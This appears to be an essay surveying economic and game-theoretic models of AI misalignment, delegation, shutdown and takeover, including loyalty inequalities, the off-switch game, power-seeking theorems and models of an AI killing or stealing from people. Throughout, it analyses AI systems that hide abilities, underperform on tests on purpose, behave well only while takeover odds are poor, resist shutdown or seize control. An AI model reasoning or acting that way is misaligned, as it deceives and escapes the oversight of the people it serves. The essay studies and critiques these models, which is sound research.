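In the economics of contracts, when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with weaker rewards. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a much more drastic result for an AI that optimizes without limit.

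In this model, the world is described by a list of attributes, and the human always wants more of each. Raising any attribute uses up resources that the others also need. The human can't change the world directly and can only give a robot a proxy, which is a score based on some of the attributes. The robot raises that score as high as possible. It has no wishes of its own and no hostility to anyone.

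Suppose a video service cares about how long people watch and about their well-being, and can measure both. On either scale, each extra unit is worth half as much as the one before. Going from 0 to 1 adds 40 in value, from 1 to 2 adds 20, and from 2 to 3 adds 10. Falling from 0 to −1 subtracts 80, and from −1 to −2 subtracts 160. Each extra unit of watch time lowers well-being by one unit. The service starts with 1 unit of watch time and 3 of well-being, and it tells an AI to increase watch time.

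| Watch time | Well-being | Total value to the service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 110 |
| 2 | 2 | 120 |
| 3 | 1 | 110 |
| 4 | 0 | 75 |
| 5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 6 | −2 | −161 |
| 7 | −3 | −481 |

The AI helps at first, but the gain is gone after two steps. From the third step on, the service would have been better off without any AI, even though the proxy keeps improving throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under two conditions, this happens with any fixed proxy that omits an attribute, and the loss eventually grows past any limit. The first condition is that the world can't move indefinitely in any direction while staying both possible and acceptable. The service meets it because extra watch time is worth less and less, while lost well-being does more and more harm. If every unit of either were always worth 20, the AI could trade one for the other forever without changing the total.

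The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If well-being could not drop below 0, the AI would stop at a total of 75 and the service would lose 35. With a floor of 2, the AI would stop at 120 and the incomplete proxy would do no harm. A law that protects what the proxy omits can therefore be as good as a better proxy.

The loss also depends on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources. The AI lowers well-being only because doing so frees resources to increase watch time. Some competition is plausible, since energy, land and attention are limited. But many good things support each other, at least for a while. If unhappy users watched less, the AI would have a reason to keep them happy up to a point.

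Their example is a content feed with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible sum of the attributes is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, optimizing it brings those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of about 14. The feed therefore gets worse only if its total started above 14, and they do imagine a start with plenty of diversity and well-being. The loss is also limited, because pushing diversity below zero would use up some of the budget of 100 instead of freeing it. They write that the example meets the conditions of their theorem, but the theorem requires that giving up an attribute always frees resources, so the example doesn't support the claim of unlimited loss.

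A proxy can also go badly wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that slightly rewarding a useful means can be enough to cause this. Suppose a system earns 100 for each delivery but then waits about 1,000 days for the next chance, which averages 0.1 a day. It has to spend money to make a delivery, and by mistake it also earns 5 for each day it holds the money. The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the delivery reward, but the system collects it every day, so it does best to keep the money and never deliver anything.

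### Correcting the proxy

The video service loses so much because it sets the proxy once and never checks it again. If it checked after every step, it would stop at 120. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose two remedies.

One remedy is a robot that leaves every unlisted attribute as it found it. If the service had resources for two more units, the AI could raise watch time from 1 to 3 without changing well-being, and the total would rise from 110 to 140. But the remedy works only if nothing but the robot changes the world. The reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, include the objection that if a growing tree's height isn't part of the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to hold it at the same height.

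The other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if nothing limits what the robot can do between checks, since it might give up a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in watch time. The only safe instruction for such a robot is to switch off at once. The model therefore also assumes that the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the checks. The human then lists the attributes on which resources currently do the most good. In the example, moving a unit from well-being to watch time at first gains 20 and loses 10, so the service lists watch time. After one step, another move would gain 10 and lose 20, so the service stops. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, provided that the human lists only the most and least valuable attributes in each round and the robot leaves the rest unchanged.

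The same reviewer objected that this requires the human to know their own values, and that anyone who did could write the complete objective. That is too strong, because comparing one more unit of one thing with one more unit of another is easier than valuing every possible world. But the service does have to notice that well-being is falling, and it may have left well-being out because well-being is hard to measure. For takeover, it matters more that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the robot must not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy, since the robot in their model never tries to. Their theorem shows that a gap in the instructions can do great harm if people can't correct it, but they don't show that an AI would prevent the correction.

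Another reviewer complained that the theorem contains little beyond its assumptions, paraphrasing it as the claim that moving arbitrarily far ends arbitrarily badly unless there is a way to do so that doesn't. The complaint is nearly right, but writing the assumptions down makes them easier to dispute. A sceptic can argue that the losses are limited, or that people will correct the proxy in time, and either would be enough to avoid the conclusion. A third reviewer doubted that general-purpose AI would ever exist, since companies build and test systems for specific tasks. That objection is weaker now that companies sell general-purpose agents.

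### Options the principal has not thought of

A principal may also leave an action out of the contract because it has never occurred to them. This unawareness differs from uncertainty, where the principal knows the possibilities but not which one is real. Carlier and Davidson expected little from models of unawareness because the harm follows almost directly from the oversight.

*Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) brought unawareness into the principal-agent model, but there the unaware party is the agent, who overlooks some of her own possible actions. Telling her about them lets her do more for the principal, but it also gives her new ways to serve herself, which the principal has to pay to make unattractive. The principal may therefore do best to offer an incomplete contract and leave her unaware. Applied to AI, this gives a developer a reason to keep some knowledge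 out of a model's training, though this would make the model less useful.

Worries about AI takeover concern the opposite case, in which the agent knows more than the principal. Suppose a principal believes that a job costs any agent 10 to do, and offers 10. An agent whose cost is 15 would turn this down, so it has a reason to tell the principal that costs can be that high. An agent whose cost is 5 takes the offer, keeps the difference and says nothing. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* gives a general proof of this pattern. If AI systems behave like these agents, we should expect them to tell us about limitations we overlooked but not about abilities we overlooked.

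Auster and Pavoni (2021) study an agent who decides which available actions to reveal. Under some conditions he hides useful ones, because a principal who sees fewer alternatives loses more by interfering with his choices and lets him keep more rent. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) finds that an investor who overlooks more contingencies tends to delegate more projects to the expert, which gives the expert a stronger reason to keep her unaware of them.

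The principal has some defences. In *Eliciting Awareness* (2023), a decision maker questions a better-informed expert over several rounds, and can guard against the worst case by choosing in each round as if the expert had nothing more to reveal. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) describes rules that reward several agents for telling the truth and for pointing out what others have missed. These rules rely on payments, so they work only if the agent gains more from being paid for the information than from using it secretly.

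So Carlier and Davidson were right about the size of the harm, since the modeller chooses how bad an overlooked action is and can make it catastrophic. They were too pessimistic about the rest, since whether an agent would mention the action, and what would induce it to, depends on incentives that the modeller has to work out.

### Delegating to an agent whose goals are unknown

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025) analyzes when a principal can still sensibly delegate while unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and which options it can reach.

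In one of its examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, or leave it shut and get nothing. She averages 2 if she always opens it. She can also let Bob decide, after he sees one of the two values that aren't in the box. If Bob shared her aims, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But he is equally likely to gain an extra 4 or lose 3 personally from opening the box, and Alice can't tell which. His choices then earn her only 1.92 on average, less than the 2 she gets by always opening the box, so she should decide for herself.

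This can reverse when the agent has options the principal lacks. In another example, Alice has three boxes and Bob has the same three plus two more, both better than any of hers. If each box is equally likely, Bob's average is 1.9 and hers is 0.67, so she could accept a bias in Bob that lowered her average by up to 1.23. But an agent's extra options also include ones such as manipulation, and an agent with much worse options can do much more damage.

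The main theorem covers a principal who is willing to delegate any decision that might arise. This is rational only if she would agree with all the agent's preferences once she learned its beliefs and goals. Near-perfect alignment is therefore necessary for handing over everything, but not for handing over a single job. The theorem supports pessimists less strongly than it may seem to, because it doesn't measure the damage from misalignment. If the condition fails, there is at least one decision the principal would rather make herself, but that decision might be trivial.

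The two sides may also disagree about how the world works. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) models a principal who knows the true probabilities and an agent who has them wrong. In small simulations with five situations and three actions, the principal promised higher payments than when the two agreed, but it paid less because the agent overestimated how much it would collect. The principal was better off. In the takeover worry, by contrast, the AI understands the world better than the principal does.

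In the reverse case of the bonus example, the principal thinks careless work succeeds 40% of the time, but it really succeeds 60% of the time. She offers the usual bonus of 25 and expects to keep 60. But the agent can expect 15 without effort and only 10 with it, so the agent works carelessly and she keeps 45. Had she known, she would have paid no bonus and kept 60 from careless work. Her mistake costs her 15, a moderate loss.

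Bergemann and his co-authors (September 2026) go furthest in combining these kinds of ignorance, with a designer who knows neither what the AI wants nor what it can do. In their main example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the AI sees, and the AI prefers to overshoot it by some bias. The human's loss is the square of the error. Without an AI, the human would always choose 0.5, for an average loss of 0.083.

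An AI that always overshoots by 0.3 causes a loss of 0.09, which is slightly worse than having no AI. If the human knows only that the bias is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances, the average bias is the same but the loss rises to 0.13, because Bergemann and colleagues show that the loss from an unrestricted AI is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. If the human puts the best possible cap on the AI's actions, the loss falls to 0.054 for the known bias and 0.057 for the uncertain one. Both are better than having no AI, and the uncertainty now adds only 0.003 to the loss.

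Setting caps is harder when AIs also differ in ability, because an able AI can pretend to be weak but not the reverse. Suppose the most able AI has a bias of 0.4, so the human would like to cap it at 0.6. A weaker AI has a bias of only 0.1 and can't go above 0.8 anyway, so it needs no cap below 0.8. The able AI then does badly on its tests on purpose to get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if bias rises with ability, testing is no better for the human than a single cap for every AI. If bias falls with ability, no AI gains by pretending, and the human does as well as if they knew everything about the AI in advance. People can investigate whether more capable systems are more or less biased, which is close to what Hanson and Christiano disagreed about.

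Some of their results are even more favourable. A weak AI monitor with its own biases that can't do the task can choose rewards for a stronger AI so that the human gets exactly the outcome they want. This works because a reward for an AI need not cost any money, so the designer can make it as large as necessary. It also assumes the AI responds to the reward as intended, however much it wants something else. The caps need a similar assumption. Bergemann and colleagues represent a forbidden action as one with an infinitely negative reward, so their AI may lie about its abilities to get a looser cap but never breaks the cap it has.

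## Adding the option to take control

In the models so far, an agent can at worst shirk, hide something or give bad advice. A model of takeover must also let the agent end the principal's power over it.

Suppose the agent expects to gain W by staying loyal. If it tries to take control, it succeeds with probability *s* and wins a prize V. If it fails, it suffers a loss L, and the attempt costs it C either way. It stays loyal as long as

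W ≥ *s*V − (1 − *s*)L − C.

This is an incentive constraint like the one in the bonus example, except that the agent's alternative to good work is a revolt. The inequality and its numbers are only an illustration. They don't come from a published model and aren't estimates of anything about real AI systems.

Let V be 1,000, and let L and C be zero. If a takeover has a 0.01 chance of success, the agent must expect at least 10 from staying loyal. If the chance is 0.1, it must expect at least 100. For a task worth 50, the principal could give the agent 10 in the first case and keep 40. In the second case it would have to give the agent 100, so it should not delegate the task. The payment needed to keep the agent loyal depends on what it could expect to gain from a takeover, not on the value of the task.

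As in the bonus model, a principal who knows all these numbers can refuse to delegate. Delegation does harm if the principal thinks the chance is 0.01 when it is 0.1, or if somebody else bears the loss. A company that collects the 50 while the whole world shares the loss from a takeover would delegate tasks that a principal acting for everyone would keep.

### What moves each variable

Greater capability raises *s*, and probably V too, since a more capable AI can do more with control once it has it, but it also makes the AI's work more valuable. If an improvement doubles the value of the task from 50 to 100 and the chance of a successful takeover from 0.04 to 0.08, the payment needed to keep the AI loyal doubles from 40 to 80, and the principal keeps 20 instead of 10. This fits Hanson's expectation that losses grow in proportion to gains. But if the same improvement raises the chance to 0.2,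 the payment rises to 200, which is more than the task is worth. The pessimistic case therefore requires the AI's chance of success to grow faster than the value of its work, at least over some range.

Monitoring lowers *s*, because people may catch the AI while it prepares. Alignment lowers V, because an AI that cares about what people want gets little from power it has seized against their wishes. It may also raise W, because such an AI may value the work for its own sake. Pay raises W if the AI wants something people can give it.

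Punishment raises L but applies only to failed attempts. The table shows how much pay would keep the agent loyal without punishment, and how much punishment would keep it loyal if its pay stayed at 50.

| Chance of success | Pay needed without punishment | Punishment needed with pay of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 100 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 8,500 |

Egorov and Sonin (2011) make the same point about autocrats in *Dictators and their Viziers*. A dictator can punish a traitor only if the dictator survives, so the dictator's incentive schemes are weak. With AI, the severity of the punishment may also be limited, because a developer can delete a model but may have nothing worse to threaten. The threat may therefore be too weak when a takeover is most likely to succeed, which is when deterrence requires the largest punishment.

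### Good conduct while the odds are poor

Suppose two agents each earn 50 from staying loyal. One values control at 40 and would never rebel. The other values it at 1,000 and would rebel if its chance of success exceeded 0.05. When that chance is 0.01, both do their work, and an observer could not tell them apart.

With L and C at zero, loyal conduct shows only that V is no greater than W/*s*. If *s* is 0.01, that rules out agents that value control at more than 5,000. If *s* were 0.5, it would rule out any that value control at more than 100. Another million days of good work with *s* at 0.01 would not lower the bound of 5,000.

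*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a prediction of this kind. Misaligned systems would behave as people prefer only while they expected supervisors to penalize them for doing otherwise, as they normally would expect during training. The high scores they earned this way would reinforce the goals that motivated the behavior. Once they noticed that training had ended, they would seek power more directly. The inequality shows only that this argument about future systems is coherent.

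It also limits what we can learn from a model's answers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer instructed to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence against the worry that an AI would wreck the world by misunderstanding its instructions, but weak evidence about V, because the model could not have gained anything by answering differently.

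An agent that expects its odds to improve has a further reason to behave well. Suppose its chance of success is 0.06 now and will be 0.5 next year. Rebelling now is worth 60, slightly more than the 50 it earns by loyalty, but if it waits, it gets the 50 and can then make an attempt worth 500. But an agent that expects its developers to replace it before next year has no reason to wait. It may try at poor odds and fail, which would give people a warning.

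The *s* in the inequality is the chance the agent believes it has. People could therefore stage an opportunity that looks real and learn how the agent behaves when it believes its chance is 0.5, even though the true chance is zero. This works only if the agent can't recognize the test, as with the mix of tests and real tasks that Chen and colleagues modeled, and recognizing it probably gets easier as the agent becomes more capable.

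### Saklakov's confrontation model

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives the value of loyalty and the value of takeover from more basic quantities. An AI earns a reward *r* in each period that it keeps running. While people are in charge, they shut it down with probability *p* in each period, and after that it earns nothing. The discount factor *g* says how much a reward one period away is worth compared with the same reward now. The value of complying forever is then

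*r* + *g*(1 − *p*)*r* + *g*²(1 − *p*)²*r* + … = *r*/(1 − *g*(1 − *p*)).

If the AI takes control instead, it loses an amount C and forgoes one period's reward. From then on it earns *r* in every period with no risk of shutdown, so taking control is worth *gr*/(1 − *g*) − C.

With *g* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, compliance is worth about 50.25*r* and takeover is worth 99*r* − C, so the AI prefers takeover if C is less than about 48.75*r*. For a less patient AI, this threshold is lower. With *g* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, it is about 3.74*r*. With *g* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5, the AI prefers compliance even if C = 0, because the reward it would forgo during the takeover period outweighs the extra future reward it would gain.

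Saklakov assumes takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s*, that the attempt itself takes away no reward, and that a failed attempt yields none. With his figures, the AI then does better by attempting takeover only if 99*rs* exceeds 50.25*r*, which means *s* must exceed about 0.51. An AI with a 1% chance of shutdown in each period should therefore not attempt a takeover that is more likely to fail than succeed. The threshold depends heavily on the shutdown chance.

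| Shutdown chance per period | Value of complying | Success chance above which a free takeover pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91*r* | 0.92 |
| 1% | 50.25*r* | 0.51 |
| 10% | 9.2*r* | 0.09 |

Oversight therefore makes revolt less attractive when people catch plots early, because this lowers *s*. But if people are quick to shut down an AI that has done nothing wrong, they lower the value of complying and make revolt more attractive.

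In this model the AI gains from control only by becoming safe from shutdown, since it earns the same *r* whether or not people are in charge. If people never shut it down, compliance is worth 100*r* and takeover at most 99*r*, so the AI never rebels. Most people who expect a takeover think an AI would also want control for the resources it brings, and that would raise its payoff from takeover.

An agent's patience helps people when it can only shirk, but works against them when it can also take control. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* contains a theorem about an agent that keeps its job only as long as it does the work properly. In the bonus example, an agent offered a bonus of 20 expects 6 if it makes an effort and 8 if it doesn't. If the principal always notices careless work and ends the job, the agent compares 6 in every period with 8 once, and makes the effort if its discount factor is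 at least 0.25.

### Whether peace can last

Saklakov then lets people respond by trusting the AI or shutting it down before it acts, while the AI can cooperate or fight. He argues that lasting peace is possible only if the AI would lose by taking over. If it would gain or break even, people who know this will not trust it, and an AI that expects a shutdown has no reason to hold back. The argument assumes that both sides are rational and know each other's incentives. The payoffs are mostly words such as "high" and "very low" instead of numbers.

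Given these assumptions, peace fails as an equilibrium when the AI would gain by betraying people who trust it. It need not fail when the AI would only break even, since neither side then gains by changing its choice. Even when the AI would gain by betrayal, open conflict need not follow. If fighting people who are ready for it leaves the AI worse off than accepting shutdown, it does better to cooperate whenever it expects them to strike. But if it cooperates, people do better to trust it, and if they trust it, it does better to fight. Neither side can settle on one choice, so each would have to act unpredictably, and they would sometimes have peace.

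A more serious problem is that Saklakov holds the chance of shutdown fixed. People who fully trust the AI don't shut it down, so the chance should be zero, and then the AI prefers to comply however little it would lose by taking over. Saklakov notes that the AI's incentive to take over might rise if it expected an attack, but leaves this out of the model. Adding this effect gives two stable outcomes, one in which people trust the AI and it deserves trust, and one in which each side expects the other to strike.

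Saklakov's conclusion that conflict is inevitable would be stronger if control gave the AI more than security. If the AI earned 2*r* per period in control, takeover would be worth 198*r* − C, where C is the cost of takeover, against 100*r* for complying with people who never shut it down. No amount of trust would then prevent conflict unless C was at least 98*r*. The case for inevitable conflict therefore depends on what the AI wants beyond its own survival, which the model takes as given.

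### A robot that keeps its off switch

Saklakov builds on two older results that are easy to confuse. One is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once (which includes disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

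Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good and always chooses correctly, proposing it is worth 6 on average, because the human blocks it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, the robot never does better by disabling its off switch, and does worse if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

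The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. In this example the robot should defer as long as the human's error rate is below 40%, the robot's chance of being wrong. If the robot were 95% sure the action was good, it should defer only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because such a robot is of little use, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. If the robot can learn the human's wishes in some other way, it could also disable the switch, find out what they are, and then decide.

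Later papers have changed the form of the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models it as a game in which the human knows how good the action is and the robot doesn't. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls that version artificial and instead has the human send the robot a message. It shows that the human has no reason to lie.

This does not contradict Saklakov, because his AI has different goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot and human have no inherent conflict, unlike a company and an employee. In the loyalty inequality, the robot gets no prize from control unless control is good for people. The game shows how humility can make a well-meaning AI accept correction. It gives an AI with other goals no reason to do so, because the human's judgement contains no information relevant to those goals.

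### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The other result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and always acts optimally. They ask what the agent would do under most goals, without assuming a particular one.

Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. Assigning the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the states in every possible order gives 24 goals. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the other 18 make it best to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If the outcomes of one choice contain a copy of the outcomes of another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first choice as favour the second.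 Since shutdown is a single state with no way out, agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most ways of scoring the game would make it best to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the real score.

Saklakov overstates the theorem. He writes that the best policy avoids shutdown for almost all reward functions, whereas the theorem guarantees only a majority or a tie. He also infers that a misaligned AI nearly always gains by confronting people, but by his own formula the AI loses if the cost is above 48.75*r*. Turner and colleagues don't include a fight with uncertain odds. In a footnote, Saklakov also credits the theorem to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose robot keeps its off switch.

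Turner and colleagues admit that real systems rarely act optimally and that real environments are not fully visible to the agent. Two later papers relax the assumption that the agent acts optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many ways of making decisions, provided that changing the decision-maker's settings can redirect it towards different targets. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. It proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent which has learned one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

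Thorstad objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the takeover argument needs an AI that wants to disempower humanity. An AI could resist shutdown so that it can go on saving whales. Turner and colleagues do expect such agents to gather resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture. Thorstad also argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he has other values.

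His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the four-state example, if 100 such states replace shutdown, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in about 97% of the rearrangements, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to sleep. If that is true, adding a Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger. If it isn't, because a clever agent would see that all the sleeping states are much the same, then counting states doesn't tell us what agents will do.

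I think this objection defeats any attempt to derive a probability from the theorems. One plausible reply is that the ways the world might go with an AI running differ more than the ways an AI might sleep. But that is a judgement about which differences the AI would care about, and the theorems can't justify that judgement.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values, because it acts on the values it has. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by considering only goals that training allows. Turner and colleagues had noted that designers try to choose good rewards, so some arrangements are more likely than others.

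Even where the theorems apply, they show only which option is better, not by how much. For the loyalty inequality, they show that V exceeds W for most goals when success is certain and requires no sacrifice. An AI with a 50% chance of success would need V to be at least twice W, and no theorem gives that ratio. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more hopeful about prediction. It accepts that the idea that AIs would seek power has some truth but limited predictive use, and argues that it predicts best for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. That fits the inequality, because a small gain in power may not be worth the trouble, while total control could be worth a great deal for almost any goal.

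### Dictators and clever viziers

Hanson wrote in 2019 that economists had not found smarter agents to be worse. Egorov and Sonin had published a counterexample eight years earlier. In their principal-agent model, a dictator hires a vizier, whom plotters may approach. A more competent vizier is better at telling the plotters apart, which makes him a greater risk to the ruler. Rulers, especially weak and vulnerable ones, therefore hire mediocre but loyal people.

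The loyalty inequality shows why this kind of competence matters. Suppose that one plot in ten has a 90% chance of success if the vizier joins, the others have a 1% chance, and the prize is 1,000. A vizier who can't tell the plots apart sees an average chance of about 10%, so an income of 100 always keeps him loyal. A vizier who can recognize the good plots will join one unless his income is at least 900. Since the plots and his part in them are the same in both cases, his better judgement alone raises the income needed to keep him loyal ninefold.

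This is a problem for Hanson's example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who he suspected would do better with cleverer advisers. In this model, a child ruler is weak and so should prefer dull ones. Hanson can answer that a ruler who understands the danger can hire a dull vizier and lose only the benefit of a clever one, which is a moderate loss. That answer depends on the ruler being free to choose. If a neighboring king hires clever viziers, as in Christiano's reply, the ruler may have to do the same.

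Later models have moved in the direction Hanson's critics wanted. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), a subordinate does work for a dictator and also chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach is writing a model with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the agent can attempt a coup to become the principal, a feature he calls "peculiar" for an agency model. These are models of human politics, and none of them shows how often competent subordinates betray their rulers. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), a co-author of the vizier paper called it a toy model, good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

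### Deterrence and the cost of checking

If pay is too expensive and the task is too useful to give up, the principal can still check the agent's work and penalize any misconduct it finds. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and size of the punishment. In the paper's model, an AI solver answers questions and gains something extra from a persuasive wrong answer, and an AI auditor decides whether to check. The auditor needs incentives too, because each check has a cost.

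Suppose the solver gains 10 from every wrong answer, checked or not, and loses 50 for each one the auditor catches. Checking at least 20% of answers deters it. Suppose also that the auditor gains 10 for each wrong answer it catches and loses 1 for each check, so it gains by checking only if more than 10% of answers are wrong. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of answers and 10% are wrong. If the principal doubles the penalty to 100, the auditor checks only 10% of answers, and 10% are still wrong. To get fewer wrong answers, the principal has to reduce the auditor's loss per check or raise its reward per catch. If the reward were 100, only 1% of answers would be wrong.

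Agarwal and colleagues add that AI systems in training won't generally settle at this equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards during training. They tested this on a small open model from the Qwen family. One copy, the solver, wrote code or declined to answer, and another wrote tests to expose mistakes. Wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% of all the solver's responses, including those in which it declined, but stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed. They ran each method only once. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a simple fixed reward (57% against 84%), but it declined far more often and solved fewer problems.

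Related work uses the threat of dismissal. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* describes a study by Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar of contracts that let users end an AI service at any time after seeing how it performs.

This kind of deterrence doesn't carry over unchanged to takeover. Agarwal and colleagues' solver can't escape its penalty, which is a change to its parameters, and it can't remove the auditor. An AI that takes control gets rid of the auditor, so checks can help only before that point. If they catch half of all attempts while the AI is still preparing, the chance of success in the first example falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the price of loyalty from 100 to 50.

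But the auditor's incentives make that hard to sustain. Agarwal and colleagues warn that oversight may weaken once a system begins to look reliable, because checks then seldom find anything. If an AI behaved well only because an attempt to take control would probably fail, its good behavior would give people a reason to check less, and an attempt would become more likely to succeed.

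## A stronger AI's choice between stealing, taxing and trading

Even an AI that is sure it would win a fight with humanity needs something to gain from fighting. It could kill people and take what they own, let them work and take a share, or pay for what it wants. Saklakov's AI earns the same reward whether or not people are in charge, so his model doesn't cover this choice. Rubi Hudson, Henry Thompson and Joshua Gans have each modeled an AI that doesn't care about people, and they disagree about whether it would leave people alone.

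### A market in which one trader can kill the others

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* starts from a textbook market in which nobody produces anything. Each consumer owns some of every good and always wants more of each. Prices settle where demand for each good equals its supply. Hudson then makes one consumer a superintelligent AI, which moves before trading begins. It can trade like everybody else, with a budget equal to the value of its own goods, or kill the other consumers, which raises its budget to the value of all the goods in the market.

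Hudson proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. With everyone else dead, the AI consumes all the goods, and some set of prices makes it want exactly that amount. It can't do better by leaving others alive, because it can't get more of any good than the total.

Suppose there are 100 units of energy and 100 of land. The AI starts with 90 of the energy and 10 of the land, and people own the rest. Each side values what it has at the square root of energy times land, so each starts at 30. If the AI trades 40 units of energy for 40 of land, each side ends up with 50 of both goods, which it values at 50. But if the AI kills people and takes what they own, it has 100 of each good, which it values at 100.

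Hudson allows for a tie between killing and trading when the AI already gets everything it wants by trading. The stated assumptions rule out such a tie, because every consumer always wants more, so killing is strictly better. Hudson admits that adding the option to kill feels "almost like cheating", since killing everybody and taking their goods is the best plan for most goals, and agents in ordinary models refrain only because they lack that option.

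The model assumes that an AI could kill everyone. Hudson expects some sceptics to doubt this, which is reasonable, but thinks an AI running as many copies could gain a huge technological lead. Economists often expect rival AIs to keep one another in check, but Hudson thinks AIs that each wanted people dead would find a way to cooperate and divide the gains, especially if only a few companies make the leading models. Anyone who relies on AI being too weak to kill everyone should also support limits on its capabilities.

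Other sceptics expect developers to choose goals that make killing unattractive. Hudson replies that nobody has specified such a goal or knows how to install one, but is optimistic about goals that an AI can fully satisfy without violence. In the example, an AI with no use for more than 50 units of each good would gain nothing by killing. But people may prefer to use AIs without such limits. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

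The remaining objection is that language models don't pursue a fixed goal. Hudson agreed that this was true of the models of the time, but he expected companies to build agents because agents perform better, and companies have since done so. However, the theorem assumes an AI that wants all the goods in the world, and an agent that works hard at one task for a day doesn't necessarily want that.

One commenter asked for a version that includes what the other consumers can produce, since the AI might be better off leaving them alive or even making them more productive. This point matters more than any of Hudson's three objections. In the example, people's 100 units of goods exist whether or not the people do. If people had to produce those goods every year, the AI would get only one year's supply by killing them.

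### Thompson's four cases

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, adds production in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, revised in June 2026. Cowen had promised to share serious models of AI doom, and a 2025 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, presented an earlier version as one economist's contribution. But the paper argues that doom is avoidable even if the AI is hostile and far stronger than people.

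Thompson's AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. In the first case, people can still punish the AI, for example by cutting its electricity or computing power. It would rather steal than trade if it goes unpunished, but it would rather trade than be punished for stealing. People will punish it only if doing so costs them less than the theft. If the theft costs them 10 and punishment costs them 20, they won't punish it, and an AI that foresees this will steal. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. This reasoning fits a single theft, but if the AI could take 10 every year, people would do better to accept a one-time cost of 20 to stop it.

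In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move part of their production to a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything, people leave for good, so it may do better to take a little each year. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It requires that a rival takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder, and that the AIs don't collude, though Hudson expects them to collude. People can take their skills with them when they leave, but not the ore in the ground.

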